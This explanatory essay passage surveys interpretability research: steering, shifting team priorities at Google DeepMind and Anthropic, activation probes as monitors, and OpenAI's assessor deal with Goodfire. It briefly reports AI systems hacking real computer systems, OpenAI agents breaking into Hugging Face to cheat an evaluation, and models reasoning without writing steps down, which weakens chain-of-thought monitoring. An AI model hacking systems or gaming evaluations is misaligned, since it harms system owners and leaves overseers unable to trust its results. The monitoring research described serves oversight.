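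Companies can build interpretability findings into their models in less visible ways. For example, OpenAI built learned attention sinks into gpt-oss, and a company could use preventative steering during fine-tuning or store a steering vector in a model's bias terms. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, so they would have no simple way to find out. A company may also keep quiet about such a method to avoid helping attackers or competitors. So if a company's publications don't mention steering, that is weak evidence that the company doesn't use it.

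There are nevertheless good reasons to expect steering to be rare in products. A company that trains its own models can usually get the behaviour it wants with a prompt or more training, and neither requires changes to the serving engine. Companies also have little reason to write about steering they tried in a product and abandoned, so published successes can't show how often the method fails.

### What the research teams now aim for

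Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team would instead work on specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They were disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. The obstacles they list include superposition, the errors SAEs still make when they reconstruct activations, and models' tendency to compensate when a researcher removes a part.

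They now begin each project with simple methods, such as prompting, steering and probes, and try more complicated ones only if those fail. They also judge a method by whether it succeeds at a concrete task. This policy came partly from their work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, and later felt this had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful. Contrary to their expectations, classifiers built on SAE features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better. They still recommend SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

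Their main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they say succeeded with a "highly incomplete understanding" of the model. They don't count it as mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was an application rather than an explanation. People who had studied the inside of models had the skills to do the audit, but the method needed only two contrasting prompts. This supports distinguishing the usefulness of interpretability researchers from that of mechanistic explanations.

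Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully, but over the past year it has given more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding out why a model did something it shouldn't have, as when Claude models attacked real computer systems.

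Lindsey argues for monitoring activations on the grounds that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A probe might catch a plan that a model never writes down, which a language model reading its text can't do. This would be a stronger reason to use probes than how little compute they need.

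Both teams say their aim is safety, and neither presents faster or cheaper inference as a goal. Most of the work on speed has come from other researchers, who took a finding such as attention sinks and developed it with ordinary engineering. So a company's interest in interpretability doesn't show that it expects the field to cut its computing costs.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

In November 2026, OpenAI began working with Goodfire as an outside assessor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules about publication and conflicts of interest.

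The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also considered acquiring Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, reportedly spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. In one breach, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who argues that individual neurons are mostly understandable.

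OpenAI might pay over $5 billion for Goodfire's staff and tools, but that price is poor evidence of how well the tools work. OpenAI had an urgent problem, and a buyer may also value a team for what it could do later or to keep it from a rival. Anthropic is among Goodfire's investors. The talks also complicate Goodfire's position as an independent assessor, since it would be judging a company that had considered buying it. Disclosure rules help readers allow for this, but the other assessors' findings would be a useful check on Goodfire's.
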